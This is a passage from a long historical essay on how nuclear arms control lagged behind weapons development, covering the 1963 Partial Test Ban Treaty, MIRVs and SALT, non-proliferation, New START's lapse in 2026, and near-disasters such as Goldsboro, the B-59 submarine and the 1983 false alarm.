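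In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty. The United States had suggested banning all tests except underground ones that registered below 4.75 on the Richter scale, which were too small to identify. The Soviet Union accepted most of this if everyone also paused the smaller tests for a few years. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Macmillan planned to meet in Paris in May to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

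As Jacobson and Stein recount, Macmillan later complained to Kennedy that the Americans had lost the treaty by worrying too much about muffled tests in big holes and so demanding far too many inspections. He had a point about the number of inspections, but the U-2 incident also ended the best chance to bargain over it. The leaders might have failed in Paris anyway, because the gap between 20 inspections and three was as wide as it would ever be, and the secret earthquake estimate was still uncorrected.

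At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It carried out about 50 tests in three months, including Tsar Bomba. Bethe judged that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the pause and had begun specific preparations by March. The United States was much less ready. Jacobson and Stein report that its Pacific test sites had run down and that it had drilled very few holes for underground tests, so it managed only nine explosions that year. It resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

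This episode damaged the case for informal promises, and American officials cited it for years. But the Soviet Union had ended the pause openly. The negotiators had spent almost three years on how to detect secret tests, and none of the seismic stations or inspection teams they discussed could have stopped a government from announcing that it would start testing again.

### The treaty

On 3 September 1961, two days after the first new Soviet test, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes. They asked for no new monitoring system, because existing instruments could detect such tests. Khrushchev refused. In August 1962 they proposed two draft treaties, one that banned all tests and required on-site inspections, and another that allowed underground tests and required no on-site inspections.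 Khrushchev rejected both.

The Cuban missile crisis that October made both leaders more eager for an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he might accept two or three inspections a year, which he considered a real concession. Talks resumed in January 1963 but soon stalled again over the number of inspections. In late May, according to the IAEA, 34 American senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban.

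In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Cold War. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said publicly that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests.

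The talks began on 15 July, with Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham representing Britain. The Soviets also wanted a non-aggression pact between East and West, but Harriman and Hailsham showed little more than polite interest. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev might act jointly against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. The delegates initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calls this one of the shortest negotiations in the history of arms control.

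The 1963 treaty was short. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. It provided for no inspectors or control commission, and any party could withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

Kennedy still had to persuade the Senate. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted that only testing "in all environments" could keep the United States superior in every area of nuclear technology. They accepted the treaty after Kennedy agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Teller still opposed it. In August Gallup found 61% of Americans in favour of Senate approval and 18% against. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

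### Which causes mattered most?

An official American history, reproduced in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), explains that a full ban was impossible in 1963 because the United States wanted on-site inspections, while the Soviet Union considered its rivals' own instruments sufficient for verification. This is a fair account of why the treaty left out underground tests, but it does not explain why the partial ban took so long.

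Between 1954 and early 1958, the United States preferred to keep testing, tied any halt to much larger agreements, and had an ally, Britain, that wanted to finish its own hydrogen bomb. These were bigger obstacles than verification, which became the main one only later. Strauss and Teller gave the reasons for delay, including a promise that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with little fallout. They still opposed a ban after 1958, but by then Eisenhower also had scientific advisers who favoured one, and the weapons laboratories could no longer decide the question by themselves.

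After that, the delay had more to do with Khrushchev. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower had already offered to ban tests in the atmosphere first and leave underground ones for later, and Khrushchev had called it a "dishonest deal". He had reason to be suspicious, because every underground test up to the end of 1958 had been American, and a partial ban would still have allowed tests underground, where only the United States had experience. The idea had also met resistance in Washington. When John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, suggested it in January 1959, Dulles called it politically impossible because the Soviet Union could then blame the Americans for ending the talks.

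By the summer of 1963 Khrushchev had several reasons to accept a test ban. His military had completed its large tests, his quarrel with China had become bitter, and a treaty that China refused to sign would isolate China. The missile crisis had also frightened both sides. Historians cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered, but none of them depended on an advance in seismology.

If Khrushchev had accepted the partial ban offered in April 1959, the agreement lag would have been under fourteen years instead of eighteen. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, many of them in the atmosphere, including the largest explosion in history. Holding out for a full ban was reasonable while one seemed close, as it did in early 1960. By the time Khrushchev turned down the partial ban again in 1961, a full ban was much less likely, and waiting for it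 meant two more years of fallout.

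## Did later arms control catch up with the weapons?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty largely ended the fallout that had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed weapons development. Later agreements capped missiles and eventually required deep cuts in warheads, usually long after the United States and the Soviet Union had built more than they needed. The last cap on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lapsed in February 2026.

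### Cleaner air and more tests

United Nations scientists estimate that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5% of the natural background. By 2000 it had fallen by more than 95%, to about 0.005 millisieverts. Testing had also nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere by the mid-1960s, and the level has dropped ever since as oceans and plants have absorbed it.

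The treaty was only partly responsible for the drop in fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union had finished their last open-air tests in late 1962, so fallout would have started to drop anyway. But their previous pause had ended with the largest series of explosions in history. After August 1963, none of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again.

France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after that year. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China set off the world's last atmospheric nuclear explosion in October 1980.

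The treaty reduced fallout much more than it limited the weapons. Governments carried out about 550 nuclear tests up to the end of 1962 and about 1,500 after that. The United States alone conducted about 700 underground tests after signing the treaty, and its laboratories used them to develop smaller warheads for missiles. Underground testing was slower and more expensive, and it ruled out bombs as large as Tsar Bomba, but the military had already lost interest in those.

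### What each agreement capped

A cap has little effect if it is set at or above what governments already have. The table compares the main agreements with what existed when governments signed them or, for New START, when it took effect.

| Agreement | What it limited | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Military use of civil nuclear material under its inspection | About 6,200 American and Soviet warheads, outside its reach |
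| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of nuclear-armed states | Five such states, and probably a first Israeli weapon |
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, for five years | 1,710 American and about 2,350 Soviet launchers, some unfinished |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to 200 interceptors each, later 100 | 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Underground tests of up to almost 5 megatons |
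| INF Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Almost 2,700 missiles, all later destroyed |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | More than 10,000 each |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Results of more than 2,000 tests |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | About 1,800 American and 1,540 Russian in 2011 |

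SALT I froze launchers near the numbers the two sides had already built or started building, and Russia was already below New START's warhead limit when the treaty took effect. The Threshold Test Ban applied only to tests after March 1976, which gave designers almost two years after the signing to finish their larger tests. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by 1987, but *The Washington Summit*, a list of agreements the Los Angeles Times published that year, records that both had pledged to observe it.

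The ABM Treaty did better because it stopped a competition in missile defences before either the United States or the Soviet Union had built many of them. It lasted thirty years. The Arms Control Association explains that the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states.

Only the INF Treaty and START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up large numbers of existing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* calls START I the first treaty to require cuts in long-range weapons. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving such weapons in four new states, so the treaty did not take effect until December 1994. By then the world's warhead total had been falling for eight years.

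The end of the Cold War probably explains more of that decline than the treaties do. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of battlefield weapons through public announcements, without a treaty. Those promises did not provide for inspections, whereas START I let each side check what the other was doing and made the cuts in long-range weapons harder to reverse.

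### How multiple warheads reopened the gap

The SALT I negotiators spent two and a half years on a limit that a new weapon was making obsolete. Early long-range missiles carried a single warhead. In the 1960s American engineers developed a final stage that carries several warheads through space and adjusts its course slightly before releasing each one at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

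*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the American decisions through government archives. Lyndon Johnson approved the programme in January 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences, which more warheads could overwhelm. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968, as his officials were settling their position for arms talks. A declassified memorandum published by the National Security Archive warned that testing a major new system just before talks would look bad around the world, and recommended that any tests go ahead without publicity. Days after the first test, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until November 1969.

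Those fifteen months mattered because a ban on testing would have been useful only until one side had tested enough. A test ban was much easier to check than a ban on deployment, since satellites and radar could observe test flights from abroad, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a finished missile held in its silo. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next year.

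That summer Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American negotiators, proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are". It would have halted MIRVs, new missile launchers and missile defences together. Smith told the National Security Council that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon would not let him offer the freeze to the Soviets. Nixon wanted to keep a technological lead now that the Soviet Union was catching up in missile numbers.

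Congress was pressing for a MIRV ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected Moscow to reject. The American offer prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspections, which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had added because he knew the Soviets would refuse them. The Soviet offer prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, without inspections. The Americans had done much of their testing and wanted to manufacture, while the Soviets had yet to test, so each government had left itself free to do what it most needed. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, quotes Smith's remark that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating.

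The United States began deploying the Minuteman III, with three warheads, later in 1970. SALT I, signed in May 1972, capped the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each. A White House letter that June listed about 5,900 warheads for the 1,710 permitted American launchers, or roughly three and a half each. Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the term of the agreement even if the Soviet Union developed its own MIRVs.

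Soviet MIRVs entered service in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to the land-based force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, the Soviet Union had far surpassed the United States by the early 1980s. Smith's agency had anticipated this in 1969, when it calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman silos.

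MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile has a single warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With ten warheads per missile, it can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Submarines and bombers would still have survived to retaliate, so a first strike was never a safe way to win a war. But MIRVs gave each side reason to fear waiting in a crisis and to build more weapons.

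Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon finds this lacking in candour, since everyone involved had known what would follow. He also doubts that verification was the real obstacle, because an official advisory panel had told Nixon that the United States could monitor a test ban without inspectors. But Nixon's side had a case for MIRVs, which were a cheap answer to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was building each year. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and tight limits on defences, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

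No one knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's freeze, because the United States never offered it, just as it had made no such offer on the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviets were behind in MIRVs and had good reason to want to catch up first, but they also wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences.

Potter (1977) rejects the common view that a workable ban on MIRVs became impossible around 1970. Negotiators partly solved the problem of counting hidden warheads by treating every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them, and SALT II used this rule in 1979. By then, a ban would have required both countries to dismantle hundreds of new missiles, whereas ten years earlier they would only have had to stop testing.

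The ABM Treaty removed the original justification for MIRVs in 1972, but the programme continued. SALT II would have limited the number of MIRVed missiles but never came into force. The first binding limit on the warheads themselves was START I, signed almost 23 years after the first MIRV test. By this measure, the agreement lag for MIRVs was five years longer than that between Hiroshima and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although the US and Soviet governments were negotiating for much of that time.

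### Fewer nuclear powers than forecast

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries went better. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study by his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel.

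Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and, almost certainly, Israel had built nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built a handful of bombs and then dismantled them. The other four never built any. McNamara was therefore right about half the countries, though he mostly expected them to go nuclear sooner than they did. Kennedy's larger forecast was far too high, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

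Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that the forecasters focused too much on technical barriers. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. Dozens of countries have since become able to make it and chosen not to, mostly because their governments decided that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

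The arrangements against proliferation began with an effort to spread nuclear technology. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 proposed an international agency to help countries use nuclear energy for civil purposes. The IAEA opened in 1957 to provide that help and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Meanwhile, American exports of reactors and training gave more countries some of the skills needed for a bomb, which was one reason for the forecasters' alarm.

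The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the IAEA's checks into a general system. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civil plants. The five that had tested by 1967 could keep theirs, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

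Robichaud describes the early treaty as a "white picket fence", which marked a boundary without stopping anyone determined to cross it. India's 1974 test persuaded other governments to strengthen the controls. Exporters drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed a group to coordinate their rules. By 1975, membership of the treaty had risen from 46 countries to 91. But inspectors still mainly checked what governments chose to declare. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote stricter rules, which about 140 countries have accepted.

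It is hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries, because those most willing to sign were often those least interested in the bomb. Some cases suggest that it mattered little. Argentina and Brazil wound down their suspected programmes around 1990, several years before they joined. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Alliances seem to have mattered more elsewhere. The United States offered its allies protection and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union kept its allies from starting.

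Still, these pressures would have been harder to apply without the treaty. It gave inspectors a legal right to enter, exporters a common standard, and governments that preferred to stay non-nuclear some assurance about their neighbours. The treaty probably did more to make other pressures effective than to restrain countries by itself. Any precise estimate of how much restraint it produced would be a guess, because we can't observe the 1970s without it.

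The treaty had much less effect on the states that already had the bomb. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

### The position in late 2026

New START had the lowest limits of any of these treaties and counted warheads more directly. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, including some in which inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. But the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, and did not count warheads in storage. The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, more than twice the 1,550 the treaty let it deploy.

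Inspections under the New START treaty ended years before its limits on nuclear weapons did. The Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi on the day the treaty expired, but Christopher Yeaw of the State Department later said, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). American officials wanted a broader deal that covered China's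 growing arsenal and Russia's many shorter-range weapons, which no treaty has ever limited. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. In September 2026, Kimball judged in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the treaty lapsed.

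If restraint breaks down, the quickest way for the United States and Russia to expand their deployed arsenals is to add warheads to missiles that can carry several (MIRVs). Both countries removed warheads from their missiles to meet the treaty limits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that they could put large numbers back relatively quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told senators that Russia might do so faster than the United States.

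Russia may already be deploying more warheads than the treaty's limit of 1,550. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, a second-hand account of SIPRI's figures, puts Russia's deployed warheads at 1,796 in January 2026, up from 1,588 in 2022, against about 1,770 for the United States. Both totals are above the limit, but this does not prove that either country broke it, because SIPRI includes bombs stored at bomber bases and the treaty counted only one per aircraft. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders have no good way to settle the question.

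The November declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin has not changed much. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) points out that most of the declaration's nuclear language repeats a joint statement from January 2022.

Lewis suggests that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China each simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, New START's old limit. He puts the United States at 659, Russia at 540 and China at about 492, or about 642 if China has filled all its new silos. On these figures none would have to cut anything, though the American and Russian ones date from 2022. The countries could do most of the counting by satellite. Like SALT I, the pledge would limit launchers but not warheads, so it might stop the three countries from building more missiles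 but would not stop them from loading more warheads onto the missiles they have. Lewis accepts this and presents the idea as a way to buy time.

No treaty now limits how many warheads or long-range missiles any of the nine nuclear-armed states may have. The surviving treaties deal mostly with testing and with the spread of weapons to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and the IAEA still inspects their civil plants. The 1963 test ban is still in force, and the Threshold Test Ban, which finally took effect in 1990, still binds the United States and Russia. The Comprehensive Test Ban is not in force because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, although American officials accused China in February of secretly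 conducting a test.

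## How dangerous was the gap, and what filled it?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although eighteen years passed without a treaty. That is weak evidence that the delay did little harm apart from the fallout, for two reasons. Governments restrained their own weapons with laws, orders and locks, some within days and others only after many years. Several accidents and false alarms also came close to disaster.

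### Who could order an attack

On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, General Groves told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb might be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". This was a new rule. Wellerstein (2018) points out in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that the July order for the bombings had told the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. Truman told his cabinet on 10 August that he had stopped the atomic bombing. One member wrote in his diary that the president disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

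Truman had made few decisions about the bomb before then. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) reviews a book in which Wellerstein argues that the president probably thought Hiroshima was a military base and did not expect a second bomb so soon. If so, the rule that only a president may order a nuclear attack began as Truman's reaction, four days after Hiroshima, to learning what he had allowed.

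Congress took just under a year to pass a law on atomic energy. The Army backed a first bill, which Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against. It failed because Congress, and eventually Truman, thought it gave soldiers too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator McMahon's rival bill put the programme under a civilian commission, the AEC. Groves objected in particular to letting civilians keep the bombs. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the Army the following January. The Baruch Plan was already in trouble at the United Nations that summer. A national law was much easier to achieve because it didn't need a rival country's consent or inspectors on foreign soil.

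Civilian custody did not last. During the Korean War, Truman transferred a small number of bombs to the armed forces. Wellerstein interprets this as part of an unspoken bargain in which military leaders got some weapons and Truman got their support for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, whose conduct of the war had alarmed him. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower delegated part of the president's authority in advance by allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. Those who received this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders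 Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

The instructions set different limits for different emergencies. Commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without asking anyone. For anything larger, they had to make every effort to reach the president first. If the Soviet Union had attacked the United States and nobody could reach him, the head of the Strategic Air Command was to attack Soviet territory. The National Security Archive explains that if the Soviet Union had attacked only American forces abroad, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against the Soviet Union itself. Burr notes that the attack abroad did not have to be nuclear. This means that a general whose troops were losing to Soviet tanks in West Germany could legally have started a nuclear war.

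Eisenhower saw the danger. He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven officers to read the instructions. But he also wanted deterrence to work. If an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his telephone lines, it would have a good reason to strike first.

Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. When it became an issue in the 1964 election, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct himself when McGeorge Bundy advised him to make a statement. Scholars first wrote publicly about the instructions in the early 1980s, so for about 25 years voters could not know that the president's sole control of the bomb had exceptions.

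### A regulator with two jobs

The AEC made nuclear weapons and also judged whether they were safe. From 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, the commission had to promote the new industry while licensing its reactors. It had the same conflict of interest over fallout, since it ran the tests and told the public they were harmless.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could be stricter with other organizations' operations than with its own. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the circuits and launch one without permission. The Navy proposed a remedy, but AEC official Richard Shay thought it inadequate, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes. This account comes from a history by William Stevens, a retired safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed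 the electrical and safety parts of American weapons. The National Security Archive published the history in 2022. Stevens also describes a 1974 letter in which Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement, but the Pentagon and the AEC mostly stalled.

Congress dissolved the AEC in 1974 and divided its work between a regulator and a research agency, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* describes. This separated the promotion of civil reactors from their safety regulation, 28 years after the original Act. The research agency took over weapons, so the people responsible for building them still largely judged their safety.

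### Bombs ready to use, and the first locks

Crews protected early atomic bombs against accidents by keeping the fissile core apart from the explosives and inserting it only when they meant to use the weapon. A Sandia review later called this safety "visible and almost absolute". In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in. They were quicker to use, but an accident could now involve a complete bomb.

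In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and Eisenhower heard in a briefing that the probability "approaches zero". Sandia's engineers were less sure. A 1959 study described safety as "a matter of playing percentages", because a weapon that could never go off by mistake would be too slow to use in a war. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces these documents.

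The United States was also placing many of these weapons with its European allies. At some Air Force sites, American custodians did not control who entered the fenced area around the armed aircraft and missiles. Kennedy and Bundy halted further deliveries until there were plans for locks, the National Security Archive reports. Sandia had recommended coded controls in October 1961, and on 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units.

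President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible purposes for a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A lock might be needed to stop one deranged individual, satisfy the law on American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would help greatly against a deranged individual and deter troops from unauthorised use, but could not fully protect a stolen bomb. Most were electromechanical devices that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a numerical code. Some bombs would temporarily get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug.

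The whole programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner assured Kennedy that, if necessary, officials could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would make the weapons as ready as before. The locks physically enforced the president's authority for the first time, but they were only as strict as the rules for releasing the codes, and delegation could still bypass his authority.

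The order for locks came almost seventeen years after Hiroshima. The late 1950s are a slightly fairer starting point, because the problem the locks were meant to address became serious only when the United States began spreading ready-to-use weapons among allied bases. Counted from then, the delay was about five years. Either way, the devices were cheap and needed no Soviet agreement.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

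On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each broke up over North Carolina. Wellerstein (2013) uses Sandia documents in *The final switch* to explain what happened to the bomb that came closest to exploding. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew were supposed to pull from the cockpit, which allowed the bomb's generator to supply power. As the bomb fell, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on. It produced the signal to fire when it hit the ground, but one switch was still set to "safe" and prevented a nuclear explosion.

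In a later review, the Sandia safety supervisor Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Sandia's engineers knew of about thirty other incidents in which this kind of switch had operated by accident.

Maggelet (2013), who writes about nuclear accidents, rejects the claim that the first bomb was one step from detonation. He explains that to arm it, two crew members would have had to send its switch a particular voltage for a particular time. He is right that nobody did this and that the switch worked as designed. But the other bomb weakens his argument, because the impact turned its switch to "armed" without any action by the crew. The impact also broke the electrical contacts, and that bomb had missed earlier steps because its parachute never opened. Still, the accident was dangerous because a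 crash could do what engineers had expected only people to do. Nobody can say whether the first bomb's switch had a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance of failing that day.

Wellerstein estimates that an explosion would have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles. Sandia's 1959 study had raised a worse possibility, that leaders might mistake an accident for the start of a war. Wellerstein doubts they would have done so in this case, since a single bomb in North Carolina would have been an odd way for the Soviet Union to start one. Two years later, McNamara cited the accident in arguing against delegating launch authority. An officer who had lost contact with Washington might not have known whether he was seeing an attack or a crash.

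### Cuba and the submarine B-59

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders were trying to avoid a war, but neither knew everything that was happening. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. American officers preparing for a possible invasion did not know that the defenders had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons.

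The US Navy also did not know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo, as Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 27 October American ships dropped small depth charges around one of them, the B-59, as a signal to surface, but the crew could not easily tell a signal from an attack.

In the best-known version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire the nuclear torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it. The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. The claim that Savitsky gave the order to ready the torpedo comes from Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, and the National Security Archive calls his account controversial. Arkhipov described the incident himself in 1997 and played down both his own part and how close Savitsky came to firing.

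Arkhipov's version is still alarming. He recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the submarine after it surfaced, firing more than 300 shells and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it. The National Security Archive, which published his recollection in English in 2022, concludes that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, but warns about sensational accounts. The safest conclusion is that a frightened, exhausted captain had a nuclear weapon, and that officers on the spot had to work out American intentions for themselves.

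### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to write to each other. One of Khrushchev's most important letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy through the American embassy, and Khrushchev had his final concession read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and it was working by 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

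The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters connected by cable, with a radio link in reserve. Officials preferred text to a telephone because it gave translators time and left a record. The hotline cost very little, and neither government had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, partly to explain the movements of their fleets.

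People had suggested a hotline before 1962, so the crisis mainly made the idea more urgent. The crisis also gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to finish the test ban. The hotline could not have helped Savitsky, who was out of touch with Moscow, but it reduced the danger that late messages would keep two leaders from stopping when both wanted to.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension at the time, when new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe and NATO was preparing an exercise. Petrov judged that the alarm was false, mainly, he later said, because a real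 American attack would have involved a great many missiles, not five. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

Many accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch in the few minutes before radar contradicted the satellites. Perhaps they would have in the tense autumn of 1983, but historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were then, and the National Security Archive quotes complaints that historians keep relying on "the same scanty evidence".

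By 1983 the Partial Test Ban Treaty was twenty years old, and the hotline, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty were also in place, but none of them dealt with faulty satellites.

### Four explanations for survival

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the classic case for deterrence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders can persuade themselves they will win a conventional war with bearable losses, but the possible destruction from nuclear weapons is so enormous and obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. In his view, a country does not need to be sure that its enemy would retaliate, because a moderate chance of losing several cities is enough to deter it. Waltz therefore expected a slow spread of the weapons to make the world more peaceful. The missile crisis fits his theory fairly well, since both leaders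 gave ground when war seemed close.

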